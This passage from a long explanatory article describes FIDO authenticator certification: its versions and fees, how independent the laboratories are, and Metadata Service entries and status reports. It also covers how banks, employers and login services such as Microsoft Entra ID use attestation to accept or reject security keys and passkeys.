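FIDO revises its test procedures as new attacks and defenses appear. It then sets a sunset date for the old version, after which it no longer accepts that version for new or delta certifications. Vendors normally have a year after a major revision and six months after a minor one. A product whose application FIDO has already approved may finish certification under the old version. In an emergency, such as a widespread flaw that affects FIDO products immediately, FIDO retires the old version at once, even for products under evaluation.

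A sunset date does not cancel existing certificates, and the policy sets no expiry date for them. A key that passed in 2019 can still be an L2 product today without having been through any test written since. A careful buyer could see this from the version fields in the certificate number. If the vendor later makes a minor change to the key, the delta certification has to use a current version.

The top two levels, L3 and L3+, are an exception. The FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Security Levels* page lists version 1.6 of the security requirements as active, and version 1.5 reached its sunset date on 10 July 2026. But vendors seeking L3 or L3+ must use version 1.5.1, which has no expiry date. The FIDO Alliance policy limits the exception to products that use the FIDO2 SE profile, so the two documents are not quite consistent. If the web page is right, improvements in later versions, possibly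 including the clearer rules on factory resets in the May 2026 draft, will not reach the top two levels until FIDO changes this rule.

### What certification costs

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certification Fees* page lists these prices:

| Certification | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, including L1 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| L1+ or higher | $9,000 | $13,500 |
| Derivative | $1,000 | $1,500 |
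| Delta | $1,200 | $1,800 |

Functional certification is a prerequisite for the higher levels, so the company with the L2 key would apparently pay FIDO $15,000 as a member and $22,500 otherwise. The laboratory bills separately, and its bill is probably larger. An L1+ evaluation takes the laboratory 40 person-days, and specialist testers are likely to charge far more than the $225 a day that would match FIDO's $9,000 fee.

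Certifications from other bodies add to the total cost at L3 and L3+. GlobalPlatform (2025) charges members $29,000 and non-members $38,000 to certify a trusted execution environment, excluding laboratory fees. A vendor can avoid this cost by building on an environment that is already certified.

Laboratories also pay the FIDO Alliance. *FIDO 공인 보안 연구소*, a Korean-language page on the Alliance's website, lists a member price of $11,500 for initial accreditation and the same for each renewal, which is due every three years. The fee in the years between is $3,800. These figures may be out of date.

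The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Accredited Laboratories* page has a search tool but gives no total, so it is unclear how many security laboratories have joined the original six. FIDO also publishes a searchable list of certified products, but counting its entries would miss any products that FIDO has certified confidentially.

### How independent is the evaluation?

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory known to be strict might lose customers to a more lenient one, and the relying parties who would suffer from a careless evaluation have no part in the contract.

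FIDO relies mainly on accreditation to vet laboratories. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* page, a laboratory must be accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and hold at least one more accreditation from a list that includes Common Criteria and GlobalPlatform. Its evaluators must also complete FIDO's training and knowledge tests. A laboratory that passed bad products would therefore risk other business as well as its FIDO work. The page still refers to the 2005 edition of ISO 17025, which ISO replaced in 2017, so some details may be out of date.

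Laboratories also have their own rules. Applus+ Laboratories, which offers FIDO evaluations, says its engineers never take part in developing products, to guarantee its impartiality. Laboratories still have close ties to the industry. For example, atsec is accredited by the FIDO Alliance and is also a member of it.

The laboratory cannot award the certificate itself, so the Security Secretariat's review is a second safeguard. Above L1, the vendor has to submit only the evaluation report for this review. The later certificate request includes the questionnaire or mapping table, but FIDO does not list source code or the full design documents among the required items. The Secretariat's staff can therefore notice a thin or inconsistent report, but they would struggle to notice an attack that the laboratory should have tried and didn't mention.

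Companies that seek certificates also help write the requirements. One working group of FIDO members defines the security requirements, and another oversees the certification programs. The 2021 edition of the FIDO Alliance requirements credits contributors from Intel, Thales and Infineon, all of which sell security technology, and from InfoGard, a testing laboratory. It would be hard to write good requirements without people who know how attacks work and which defenses are practical, but they also know which requirements their own products would fail. Changes to the requirements need a supermajority, which makes it difficult for one company to weaken them but also lets a minority of vendors block a stricter rule.

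Relying parties see little of the process. FIDO keeps evaluation reports in an encrypted database and does not share them, so a bank cannot learn whether a key passed easily or on the third attempt. A vendor can also ask for confidential certification. Only the two secretariats, FIDO's executive director and any laboratory involved then know about the product. The requirements are the same, and FIDO asks the vendor every three months whether it still needs the secrecy. This option seems fairly harmless, because it suits products that are not yet on sale and the vendor cannot use FIDO's certification mark until the secrecy ends. The closed reports are a bigger limitation, because they prevent outsiders from comparing how thorough the laboratories are.

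A vendor that disagrees with a decision can file a dispute, which a team of FIDO staff and members assesses and routes to the right people. The policy gives relying parties no equivalent way to argue that a decision was too lenient, although anyone can report a security flaw. If a vendor has falsified documents, FIDO's board can make it repeat the certification, revoke its certificates or expel it from the alliance. The Security Secretariat can also revoke a certificate over a false statement on any FIDO form, though the vendor normally has 30 to 180 days to resolve the matter first.

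FIDO does not cover a relying party's losses if a certified device fails. It certifies on a "best-effort basis" and gives no warranty. It will not accept liability to a relying party for a successful attack on a certified authenticator at any level, or sign a contract that makes it responsible. It could hardly accept that liability at its current fees, since one serious fraud at a bank could cost more than years of fees. FIDO therefore risks its reputation rather than its money when it approves a weak product.

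## The metadata record and the signed file that carries it

For each AAGUID it lists, FIDO's metadata gives the authenticator model's certification level, any known flaws, and the certificates that the model's attestations should chain back to.

Two specifications define the format. One covers the metadata statement, which records the properties of a single authenticator model. The other covers the Metadata Service (MDS), which combines these statements with each model's status in one signed file. Both specifications have been at version 3.1 since May 2025, and FIDO published a revision of both, numbered 3.1.1, in January 2026.

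### A sample entry

Suppose the small company with the fingerprint key obtains its L2 certificate, lists the key in the service and later has to fix a flaw. Its entry, shortened and without most of the brackets, might look like this:

```
 1  no: 312
 2  nextUpdate: 2027-01-04
 3  aaguid: 3b8e6c1a-52d7-4f09-9a41-c07d15be8f26
 4  description: Harbor Fingerprint Key
 5  authenticatorVersion: 7
 6  attestationTypes: basic_full
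 7  keyProtection: hardware, secure_element
 8  userVerificationDetails: [fingerprint_internal], [passcode_external]
 9  attestationRootCertificates: MIIB8zCC...
10  status: FIDO_CERTIFIED_L2         2026-02-16  authenticatorVersion: 5
11  status: USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS  2026-08-03  authenticatorVersion: 5
12  status: UPDATE_AVAILABLE          2026-09-21  authenticatorVersion: 7
```

Lines 1 and 2 apply to the whole file, which is edition 312. FIDO should publish the next edition by 4 January 2027.

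Line 3 is the model identifier (AAGUID), which the server uses to find the entry. Firmware updates normally leave it unchanged, but the company would have to assign a new one if it replaced the fingerprint check with voice recognition. Line 4 is a readable name, meant for the administrators who write acceptance policies.

Line 5 gives the lowest firmware version that still deserves trust. The FIDO Alliance recommends that servers assume a higher risk for any device with older firmware.

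Line 6 means that the authenticator signs attestations with a key that has a certificate from the vendor. A model limited to self-attestation would have a different value in line 6 and no certificates in line 9.

Line 7 indicates that the keys are kept in a secure element. Under FIDO's definition of this field, an attacker should have to break the secure element itself to extract a login key or the attestation key, or to insert false details into an attestation.

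Line 8 lists a fingerprint on the device and a PIN typed on the computer as alternative ways to verify the user. If one pair of brackets contained both methods, the user would have to pass both. At login, a flag in the signed data shows that the user passed one of the alternatives.

Line 9 contains the root certificate, which the server needs in order to check an attestation. A vendor may list several, since different production batches may have different roots. If one root covers several models, the certificate in each device must identify its model, because otherwise a server could mistake the vendor's cheapest security key for its best one.

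Lines 10 to 12 are status reports. In February, FIDO certified the key at L2 with firmware version 5. In August, it warned that malware could get around the fingerprint or PIN check. In September, the company released version 7 to fix the problem.

A real entry has many more fields, and two of them affect trust. The first, `isKeyRestricted`, shows whether the authenticator limits its login keys to signing valid FIDO messages. FIDO does not require this limit below L3, so a relying party can use the field to find L2 products that have it. If the vendor leaves the field out, servers have to assume the keys are restricted.

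The other, `multiDeviceCredentialSupport`, shows whether login keys can leave the device. The value "unsupported" means they cannot, so the statement's security claims apply to every key. FIDO certification does not cover the security of keys that users can copy between devices.

### Which fields certification checks

The vendor writes the whole metadata statement. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2026), a review draft, the Security Secretariat compares the mandatory fields with the product when a vendor applies for L1 certification, and an accredited laboratory does so at L2 and above. The mandatory fields include the AAGUID, firmware version, attestation type, key protection and user verification methods. From L2 up, they also include the strength of the cryptography and the operating environment. If the vendor later publishes its statement, these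 fields must match those checked during certification.

The check goes no deeper than the rest of the evaluation, so at L1 a claim such as "secure_element" rests mostly on the vendor's own explanations.

The draft makes the root certificate field mandatory only for authenticators that use ECDAA, an anonymous form of attestation. But under the metadata specification, the field does not apply to ECDAA, which uses its own trust anchors. Read literally, the rules require a check of the root certificates only for authenticators that do not need them. This is probably a drafting mistake, and evaluators may well check the certificates anyway. *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2020) already had the same wording. The wording is worth correcting because a wrong root certificate could let someone else's devices pass as the certified model.

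Fingerprint accuracy gets less scrutiny. A vendor may state a false acceptance rate, which is the chance that the reader accepts the wrong person's finger. With several enrolled fingers, the overall rate is roughly

overall false acceptance rate ≈ number of enrolled fingers × rate for one finger

A false acceptance rate of 0.002% per finger becomes about 0.01% if the user enrolls five fingers. Vendors report this rate themselves in the `selfAttestedFAR` field, and nobody has independently verified it unless the fingerprint reader has passed FIDO's separate biometric certification. Authenticators can be certified up to L2 without providing any biometric fields.

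The file also lists products that FIDO has never certified, according to Token2's *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*. For these, the relying party has only the vendor's own claims to rely on. FIDO accepts no responsibility for errors in any entry. Its *Metadata Usage Terms (for Relying Parties or Service Providers)* provide the data "as is", with no guarantee that it is accurate or complete.

### Downloading and verifying the file

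FIDO publishes the file at a fixed web address, where anyone can download it without an account. The file is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data. It has a header, a payload with all the entries, and a signature:

signature = Sign(FIDO's signing key, header ‖ "." ‖ payload)

A relying party's server processes it roughly as follows:

1. It obtains the root certificate for FIDO's signature and stores it. FIDO currently uses a root from GlobalSign, a commercial certificate authority.
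2. It requests the file and can include the serial number of the copy it already has. If there is no newer edition, the service replies with a short "not modified" message.
3. It finds the signing certificates, either in the header or at an address given there. That address must be on the same website as the file.
4. It checks the chain of certificates up to the stored root and confirms that the issuers have not revoked any of them.
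5. It verifies the signature, and ignores the file if this fails.
6. It compares the serial number with that of its stored copy, and ignores the file unless the new number is higher.
7. It saves the file and goes through the entries, updating the models whose status has changed.

The server can then look up a model in its own copy while a user registers, so logins do not depend on FIDO's website being available. A relying party that does not want to depend on FIDO for metadata can get it from vendors or run its own source.

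The single signature protects all the entries, so an attacker who changed "L1" to "L3" in one entry would invalidate the whole file. The serial number prevents an attacker from supplying a genuine but older edition from before FIDO announced a flaw. FIDO increases the number by exactly one each time, so a server can also detect whether it has missed an edition.

Neither protects a server if an attacker or a broken network connection blocks its downloads, because the server keeps its old copy. The next-update date should reveal the problem, since a new edition must exist by then even if no entry has changed. However, the FIDO Alliance specification only recommends downloading by that date and contains no instruction to stop using an overdue copy, so a relying party would have to add its own alarm.

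### How often to refresh

The relying party decides how often to check for a new edition, and FIDO's advice is inconsistent. The specification recommends checking once a day for typical applications, while the FIDO Alliance web page for the service suggests once a month because the data rarely changes. HCL Software's *Passkey Authenticator Metadata* describes a server product that downloads the file monthly. The document also says that FIDO generally updates the file on the first day of each month.

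Monthly downloads are adequate for names and icons but less so for warnings. If FIDO issued an extra edition on 3 August to warn about the fingerprint key, a server that had downloaded the file on 1 August might accept new registrations from that key for another four weeks. The daily check uses very little data, since the service sends the whole file only when there is a new one.

### Status reports

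FIDO sorts the status values into three groups:

| Group | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | NOT_FIDO_CERTIFIED | No FIDO certificate |
| | SELF_ASSERTION_SUBMITTED | The vendor has sent FIDO a self-certification checklist |
| | FIDO_CERTIFIED | Passed functional certification; FIDO is replacing this value with L1 |
| | FIDO_CERTIFIED_L1 to L3plus | Certified at the stated level |
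| | FIPS140_CERTIFIED_L1 to L4 | Certified under the US standard for cryptographic products |
| | REVOKED | FIDO has decided that nobody should trust the model |
| Security notification | USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS | Malware can get around the PIN or biometric check |
| | ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE | An attestation key is no longer secret |
| | USER_KEY_REMOTE_COMPROMISE | A weakness exposes login keys, for example because they are predictable |
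| | USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE | Someone holding the device can extract login keys |
| Information | UPDATE_AVAILABLE | New firmware or software is available |

A certification report can include the certificate number and the version of the security requirements, so a server can recognize an old evaluation automatically.

When an attestation key leaks, the report can include the certificate of the affected batch, so relying parties can distrust that batch and keep accepting the others. If the report includes no certificate, FIDO advises relying parties to reject every new registration from that authenticator model.

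FIDO groups the REVOKED status with the certification statuses, although it is the strongest warning on the list and is meant for cases such as a fraudulent product or a deliberate backdoor. A server programmed to react only to the security notification group would not respond to it.

Servers must also ignore any status they do not recognize. This lets FIDO add new statuses without breaking old software, but old software would silently ignore a new type of warning.

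### Firmware versions and the latest report

Each status report can contain a firmware version, whose meaning depends on the status. It is the lowest certified version in a certification report, the lowest affected version in a warning, and the new version in an update. So in the sample entry, the flaw affects version 5 and presumably version 6, and version 7 fixes it.

A certification also carries forward to later firmware until there is a new status report. If the company released version 6 without telling FIDO, the file would still imply that version 6 was certified at L2. Both the relying party and FIDO depend on the vendor to report its changes.

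The latest report must reflect the model's current status. If that report is UPDATE_AVAILABLE, the update should address at least all the problems in earlier reports. Inaba, a developer, raised this case in an online forum with an example of two warnings followed by one update. Under FIDO's rule, the update should fix the problems reported in both warnings.

The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because a single list contains grades, warnings and updates. In the sample entry, the latest report is an update with no certification level, so the server has to look back to line 10 for the L2 grade. If the company had received a FIPS certificate in late August, before it fixed the flaw, and FIDO had added it to the end of the list, the latest report would show the certificate but not the open flaw. To be safe, a server should therefore read the whole list and treat a warning as open until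 a later update resolves it.

The rules for updates also conflict when an update is cosmetic. A vendor must raise the minimum version in the metadata statement (line 5) when an update fixes a severe security problem, but the version in every UPDATE_AVAILABLE report must match that minimum. A vendor announcing a cosmetic update would seemingly have to either declare all its older firmware untrustworthy or break the second rule.

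### Can a relying party learn the firmware version?

This version information is of limited use to a relying party that does not know which firmware a user's device is running. An authenticator can report its firmware version to the browser or operating system, but W3C's interface has no field for passing it to the website. An employer could use its own software to read the version on computers it manages, but a bank cannot do this on its customers' computers.

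The main alternative is the attestation certificate. FIDO has defined a certificate field for the firmware version, and the specification directs relying parties to look there for a device's current version. Inaba believed that only attestations from TPMs revealed it. The certificate field makes it possible for other devices too, but with several limits:

- The field is optional. Waite (2023), in *Add packed attestation optional firmware version attribute*, proposed describing it in the WebAuthn standard on that basis.
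- Vendors may use their own fields instead. Yubico's *FIDO Product OID Arc* defines one that stores the version as three numbers, so a server has to know how to read it and compare it with the single number in FIDO's file.
- By default, W3C's interface requests no attestation.
- The relying party sees the certificate only at registration. If the user updates the device a year later, the relying party will not find out unless the user registers it again.

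The number may also be out of date from the start, because a firmware update cannot change the contents of a signed certificate. Unless the vendor issues a new certificate and installs it with the update, the field shows the version the device had when it left the factory. This is less of a problem for devices whose firmware nobody can update, since their version never changes.

A bank might therefore know that the fingerprint key is safe on version 7 but not on version 5, and still be unable to tell which version a customer has. It would have to either trust customers to install the update or treat every key of that model as vulnerable.

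### FIPS 140 results

Version 3.1 puts FIPS 140 results in the same list as FIDO's levels. The specification gives no reason, but the likely one is that a server can then check both with one lookup in the file. US federal agencies generally have to use cryptographic products certified under FIPS 140, and some other regulated buyers follow the same standard.

FIPS 140 grades the component that performs cryptography from 1 to 4, so FIPS level 2 does not indicate whether a device would reach FIDO's L2. The file also gives the edition of the standard and the FIPS certificate's expiry date.

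The physical security level has a separate field because it can differ from the overall level. FIPS 140 grades several areas, and a product's overall level is the lowest of those grades. A security key with level 3 physical protection and level 2 results elsewhere is therefore level 2 overall. A buyer worried about stolen devices cares most about physical protection, but couldn't tell from the overall level that the key has level 3 protection. US government guidelines for high-security logins have also set separate minimums for the overall and physical levels.

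The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2025) does not include the FIPS fields in its list of mandatory security fields. The 2026 draft adds them, so evaluators should start checking them once FIDO adopts the draft. Until then, a relying party can follow the link in the status report to the original FIPS certificate.

### Lists of individual untrusted devices

Most of the file concerns whole models, but an entry can also link to a list of individual devices that nobody should trust. The entry includes a hash of the list, so a server can detect tampering. FIDO removes a device from the list if it turns out to be trustworthy.

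Each item on the list consists of a date and a device's secret key. The secret key is included because under ECDAA every device has its own attestation key, but its signatures do not reveal which device made them. To recognize signatures from a bad device, the server has to test them against that device's secret key. FIDO therefore cannot list a device on suspicion alone, but only after someone has extracted its key.

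The lists appear useless for FIDO2 security keys, because FIDO's metadata supports ECDAA only for authenticators that use its older UAF protocol. FIDO2 keys usually share an attestation key across a batch, so if that attestation key leaks, FIDO can warn about the batch but cannot identify the compromised device.

### Models missing from the file

Vendors must submit metadata to FIDO for certification, but listing it in the service is optional. The file may therefore omit some certified devices, although FIDO's web page describes it as a complete registry.

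A relying party that finds no entry for an AAGUID cannot tell whether the model is certified but unlisted, uncertified, or invented by an attacker. It also lacks the root certificate needed to check the attestation. It can ask the vendor for the metadata directly, which is practical for an employer buying 5,000 keys but not for a website whose user is waiting to register. So a vendor that sells to the general public has a good reason to publish its metadata, while one that supplies a few large employers may not bother.

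Entries can also disappear. Under FIDO's usage terms, each vendor owns its statement, and relying parties must promptly delete any statement that is no longer in the latest file. After a deletion, existing users could still log in, because the server has stored their public keys. But the server would no longer have the root certificate for checking new registrations, and the file would no longer list the model's past flaws.

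## How relying parties accept or reject devices

FIDO publishes certification levels and warnings, but each relying party decides which devices to accept. Under the FIDO Alliance specification, relying parties choose how to treat a model that has no certificate or has a known flaw. However, they should refuse to register models with the REVOKED status.

### The decision step by step

An authenticator provides an attestation only when the user registers it, so a relying party does most of its checking then. Its server goes through roughly these steps:

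1. Ask the browser for attestation. The usual setting is "direct", since the default is to request none.
2. Read the model identifier (AAGUID) in the response.
3. Find the entry for that AAGUID in the stored copy of FIDO's metadata file.
4. Check the certificate chain up to a root certificate in the entry, then verify the signature on the attestation. If the attestation certificate also contains an AAGUID, make sure the two match.
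5. Read the status reports to find the model's certification level and any open warnings.
6. Compare the results with the relying party's policy.
7. Accept the device, reject it or ask for more proof.

The AAGUID in step 2 is an unverified claim. An attacker can send the AAGUID of an L3+ model, but the server will then look up that model's root certificates. An attacker without an attestation key certified under one of them fails at step 4.

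In step 7, a bank might ask for more proof by having the customer confirm the registration on a device the bank already recognizes. An employer might check the device's firmware with its own management software.

The server should keep the AAGUID after registration because a model's status can change. Jayawickrama (2022), in *MDS Validations during Authentication*, asked other FIDO developers whether servers also have to check metadata at login. Thomas Duboucher replied that attestation happens only at registration, but relying parties should update the status of registered devices whenever the metadata changes. John Bradley advised keeping the attestation certificate too, so a leaked key affects only one batch of devices.

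### When evidence is missing

Many registrations arrive without an attestation, and the AAGUID alone proves nothing about the device. A relying party might reject devices that fail the checks but accept those that send no attestation. This policy could help an honest customer who has a recalled key, but it does little against an attacker, who can leave the attestation out. A relying party that wants to keep out fake or weak devices has to reject unattested ones as well, or at least give them less access.

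A valid-looking attestation from a model with no metadata entry is harder to judge. Bradley suggested that sites that filter devices download the metadata file again when they receive an unknown AAGUID, since the server's copy may be out of date. If the model is still missing, the relying party can use metadata from the vendor. Yubico's *Authenticator Enforcement Best Practices for Identity Providers* advises companies that run login services to let their customers add such entries, with at least the AAGUID and the root certificates. It notes that a device without an entry is not necessarily insecure, since some large organizations order keys with custom identifiers and prefer not to publish them.

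Yubico sells security keys and benefits if login services accept unlisted models, but its point is sound because listing is optional. An administrator who adds the wrong root certificate could let in counterfeit devices, so Yubico recommends validating the certificates independently and logging every change. A public website will usually reject an unlisted device or treat it as unattested instead of adding its root certificate.

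A failed signature or certificate check is a good reason to reject a device, though it doesn't prove an attack. Microsoft warns vendors that verification can fail if they have not published all their root certificates with FIDO.

### One policy applied to three keys

Suppose a bank accepts an authenticator only if it is certified at L2 or higher, keeps its keys in hardware and has no open security warning. Three customers each try to register an authenticator of a different invented model, and every attestation passes the signature and certificate checks. The third model is the fingerprint key from the sample metadata entry.

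| | Alder Card | Birch Key | Harbor Fingerprint Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification level | L3+ | L1 | L2 |
| Key protection | Secure element | Secure element | Secure element |
| Warnings | None | None | User verification bypass, from version 5 |
| Update | None | None | Version 7 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject | Depends on firmware |

The Alder Card meets all three conditions. The Birch Key fails the first. It may be as well built as an L2 key, but no laboratory has checked its vendor's claim about the secure element.

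The Harbor key meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the firmware in the customer's own device. The warning applies if

5 ≤ firmware version < 7

The bank's best source for the version is the attestation certificate, which may or may not include it:

- **Version 7:** The key left the factory with the repaired firmware, so the bank accepts it.
- **Version 5:** The key left the factory with the flaw. The customer may have installed the update since then, but the certificate would still show version 5.
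- **No version:** The bank cannot tell whether the key has the flaw.

A strict bank would reject the key in the last two cases. This flaw lets malware get around the fingerprint or PIN check, so a bank could instead limit the damage by accepting the key as one factor and asking the customer to confirm payments on a separate device.

Vendors can avoid much of this difficulty by giving repaired firmware a new AAGUID, and Yubico describes such repairs as one reason to issue one. The bank can then accept the new AAGUID and reject the old one without knowing the version number. Yubico (2025) explains how to require firmware 5.7 in Microsoft's login service this way. However, the new AAGUID may not have its own certificate yet, in which case the bank's policy would reject the repaired key. Yubico suggests temporarily allowing an uncertified model if the old flaw is more dangerous than the lack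 of a certificate.

Off-the-shelf software may not handle these cases correctly. According to pkg.go.dev's *metadata* (2025), one function in version 0.12.3 of go-webauthn, a server library for the Go programming language, passes a model only if its status reports include every status on a desired list and none on an undesired list. If the bank lists the user verification bypass as undesired, this function will reject every Harbor key, including those with version 7, as long as the old warning stays in the file. "L2 or higher" is also awkward to express, because a model would need every level on the desired list, not just one. The bank would need to write some code of its own to handle these cases.

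### Fixed thresholds and risk scores

The bank's policy is a fixed threshold, meaning that a device either meets every condition or fails. A risk score instead adds up evidence about the device and the situation. In this invented version, higher scores mean more risk:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| L3 or L3+ | 0 |
| L2 | 1 |
| L1 or L1+ | 2 |
| No attestation | 3 |
| Security warning that may apply | +2 |
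| Login from a new computer | +2 |
| Large payment to a new recipient | +2 |

The bank accepts a score of 3 or less, asks for more proof at 4 or 5, and refuses at 6 or more. Checking a balance with the Birch Key from a familiar computer scores 2, so the bank accepts it. Making a large payment to a new recipient from a new computer with the same key scores 6, so the bank refuses. With the Alder Card, the same payment scores 4, so the bank asks for more proof.

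This treats the Birch Key more sensibly than a flat rejection would, and it can use evidence that appears only after registration, such as the signature counter, which many authenticators increase with each login. W3C explains that if the counter fails to rise, someone may have cloned the authenticator, although a fault or messages arriving out of order could also cause this. A counter that fails to rise is therefore too ambiguous for an automatic rejection, but it could reasonably add a point or two.

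With a score, good evidence on one item can hide a serious problem on another. A Harbor key of unknown version gets 1 point for L2 and 2 for the warning, so the bank accepts it for ordinary logins from a familiar computer. But the flaw helps malware, and logins from a familiar computer get the lowest score even though the malware would most likely be on that computer.

The points are also guesses. To set them properly, the bank would need to know how much more often attackers succeed against L1 keys than L2 keys, which FIDO's levels do not provide. A threshold involves guesswork too, but an auditor can check it easily, and vendors know in advance what they have to achieve.

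A bank can combine the two methods. It could refuse all revoked models, require an L2 key for its own administrators, and use a score for everything else. Badly chosen points would then affect only the less dangerous decisions.

### What login systems check in practice

The clearest public example is Microsoft Entra ID, a login service that many employers use for email and other applications. If administrators turn on the "Enforce attestation" setting, Microsoft requires an attestation that chains to a root certificate in FIDO's metadata. It also requires FIDO2 certification "at any level", so it accepts an L1 key as readily as an L3+ key.

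Microsoft's list of eligible models shows how each model connects and whether it has a fingerprint reader, but not its certification level. Two products on the list include a level in their names, "SECORA ID V2 FIDO2.1 L1" and "Precision InnaIT Key FIDO 2 Level 2 certified", but the setting does not distinguish between them.

An employer can allow or block particular AAGUIDs, so it could build its own list of models at L2 or higher, but it would have to look up the levels and maintain the list itself. According to Microsoft, attestation enforcement applies only at registration, so passkeys registered earlier without attestation continue to work, while AAGUID lists apply at every login. An employee whose model is removed from the allowed list can no longer log in with it. Without enforced attestation, Microsoft advises treating these lists as a guide instead of a strict control.

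Different groups of users can have different rules, which Microsoft calls passkey profiles. In Microsoft's example, IT administrators, executives and engineers must use attested passkeys that stay on one device, while HR and sales staff may use synced passkeys without attestation. A passkey has to satisfy only one of the profiles that apply to its user, so an administrator who also belongs to the sales group can use a synced passkey without attestation. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID will auto-enable passkey profiles, synced passkeys* reported that Microsoft would turn these profiles on automatically from March 2026.

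Enforcing attestation can exclude Microsoft's own products. *Enable Microsoft Entra passkey on Windows* (2026) covers passkeys stored in Windows Hello, the login system built into Windows. These passkeys were in public preview at the time and did not support attestation, so employees could not register them if their employer enforced it.

Microsoft loads FIDO's file once a month, and a new model may wait up to four weeks for recognition. New warnings presumably face the same delay, unless Microsoft handles them separately. Rublon, another login provider, says it downloads the file weekly and turns it into a list of allowed models (Rublon, 2025).

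Developers who build their own login pages have to take extra steps to check devices. SimpleWebAuthn's *Metadata Service* documents a JavaScript server library in which metadata checks are optional and "not required for typical use". To enable them, a developer has to start the metadata service and change the attestation setting to "direct".

Shibboleth's *WebAuthnMetadata* describes a login server whose metadata support is off by default. It warns that past changes to FIDO's file have caused errors when the software read it. Administrators should therefore download the file themselves and test each new edition before using it. They also have to restart the server to load it. These precautions are sensible, but they delay the response to a warning in the file.

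Some websites may use metadata only to label passkeys. FIDO offers a separate Convenience Metadata Service with names and icons that help users recognize their passkeys on a settings page. The data is unsigned, and SimpleWebAuthn warns developers not to base any security decision on it.

No one appears to have published how many websites request attestation or how many use certification levels. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) scanned 100,000 popular websites and found that 11.3% supported passkeys. Many of those relied on an outside login provider, so a few providers may decide which devices a large number of websites accept.

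Websites' use of attestation would be harder to measure than their support for passkeys. A website requests attestation during registration, which often requires an account, and its policy is hidden on the server. A researcher would have to try registering authenticators of several levels at each website and see which ones it refused. Until someone does this, the evidence is mainly product documentation, which suggests that certification levels have little direct effect on logins. They may affect purchasing more, since an employer can choose L2 keys and then allow only those AAGUIDs.

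### Why consumer websites seldom filter

A consumer website that rejects a passkey may make its user less secure. McConvey (2026), in *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*, reported in October that passkeys remained a secondary way to log in. A customer whose passkey fails the check will therefore often fall back on a password, which a fake website can steal, even though an unattested passkey would have prevented the theft.

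The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly argues in *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to its guidelines for government logins, that missing attestations should not block passkeys on services for the general public. Few consumer products provide attestation, and NIST expects a strict requirement would push people toward weaker methods such as codes sent by phone.

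NIST's position on attestation has shifted somewhat. Authsignal, a login software company, quotes an April 2024 supplement that said attestations "SHOULD NOT be used" for broad public-facing applications. Commenting on a later draft, Saxe, in *Comment Template for: NIST SP 800-63-4 Suite*, proposed that services collect attestations wherever authenticators offer them and use them to judge how much confidence to place in a device. NIST (2025) published the final guidelines in July, with very similar advice on judging confidence. A public service can thus give extra credit for an attestation without requiring one, which fits a risk score better than a threshold.

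Privacy is another reason not to request attestation. An attestation tells the website which model of authenticator the user owns, and according to Shibboleth, users must consent to sending it. The request can add a confusing question to a process that websites want to keep short. A website that doesn't plan to reject any device gains little from asking.

### Synced passkeys

Synced passkeys make filtering even harder because they provide no attestation and FIDO's certification does not cover their security. A website that required L2 would have to turn away customers who use ordinary passkeys from Apple's or Google's password managers.

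The authenticator's response to the website includes two flags. "Backup Eligible" means the passkey can be copied to another device, and "Backup State" means it has been. NIST lets agencies use the first flag to restrict synced passkeys, but advises against rejecting members of the public because of the second. Saxe argued that without an attestation, services should distrust these flags as they would any other data from the user's computer. Unattested flags are useful for sorting honest users, but malicious software could set them to any value.

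NIST sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels (AAL), of which AAL3 is the strictest. Synced passkeys can reach AAL2 if they meet NIST's other requirements, but not AAL3, because it requires keys that nobody can export. Those keys must be in an isolated environment protected by hardware, or in a separate processor with a controlled connection to the user's device.

The main risks come from the syncing service. An attacker who takes over a user's cloud account through its recovery process may obtain the passkeys stored there. Some services also let people share passkeys, so a successful login might come from a relative or colleague. Websites usually cannot tell how well the service guards against either problem. NIST recommends checking the login or the device for other signs of risk, but points out that codes and other authenticators supplied by users have similar weaknesses.

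For most consumer accounts, a synced passkey is still a large improvement on a password. It resists phishing, and a customer who loses a phone does not lose access to every account. A bank could reasonably accept synced passkeys for everyday use and require a stronger device for unusually large transfers.

### Workplaces and regulated services

Filtering makes more sense for an employer, which can buy approved security keys for its staff, replace lost ones at a help desk and explain the rules in advance, so few people are locked out for long. An employer also has reason to filter because one stolen administrator account could expose the whole company. Microsoft advises organizations with high security needs to enforce attestation and allow only approved authenticators whose private keys stay on one device.

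Checking attestation is useful even if the employer issued every key itself. For example, an attacker who briefly takes over an employee's session may try to register their own passkey so that they can return later. They can do this with a short program unless the employer enforces attestation and accepts only approved models.

Some services also have outside obligations. NIST says verifiers in federal enterprise systems should use attestation to check what an authenticator can do and where it came from. These systems serve government employees, contractors and partner organizations, not the public. In the developers' discussion, Bradley believed that some users of FIDO under eIDAS, the European Union's rules on electronic identification, had to check daily for revocations and security problems. According to the FIDO Alliance specification, some industries may also need to document their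 device policies for auditors.

Even in these settings, employers should allow exceptions. Yubico advises login services to warn customers about devices below the default standard but let them make the final choice. Without exceptions, an employer might be unable to test a new model or quickly replace a flawed one. A careless administrator could also use an exception to approve a bad device, which is a good reason to log exceptions and review them regularly.

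### Enterprise attestation

The attacker in the earlier example could buy a key of the approved model and register it, and the attestation would be genuine.

The serial number in an enterprise attestation can close this gap. When the employer orders 5,000 keys, the vendor can provide a list of their serial numbers. At registration, the server checks the attestation as usual and then looks for the serial number on the list. It rejects the attacker's key because the employer never bought it. The employer can also record which employee has which key, and refuse to re-register a key reported stolen.

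If the vendor has built into the key a list of the websites that may receive its serial number, an employee can use the same key for a personal account on another site without revealing that number.

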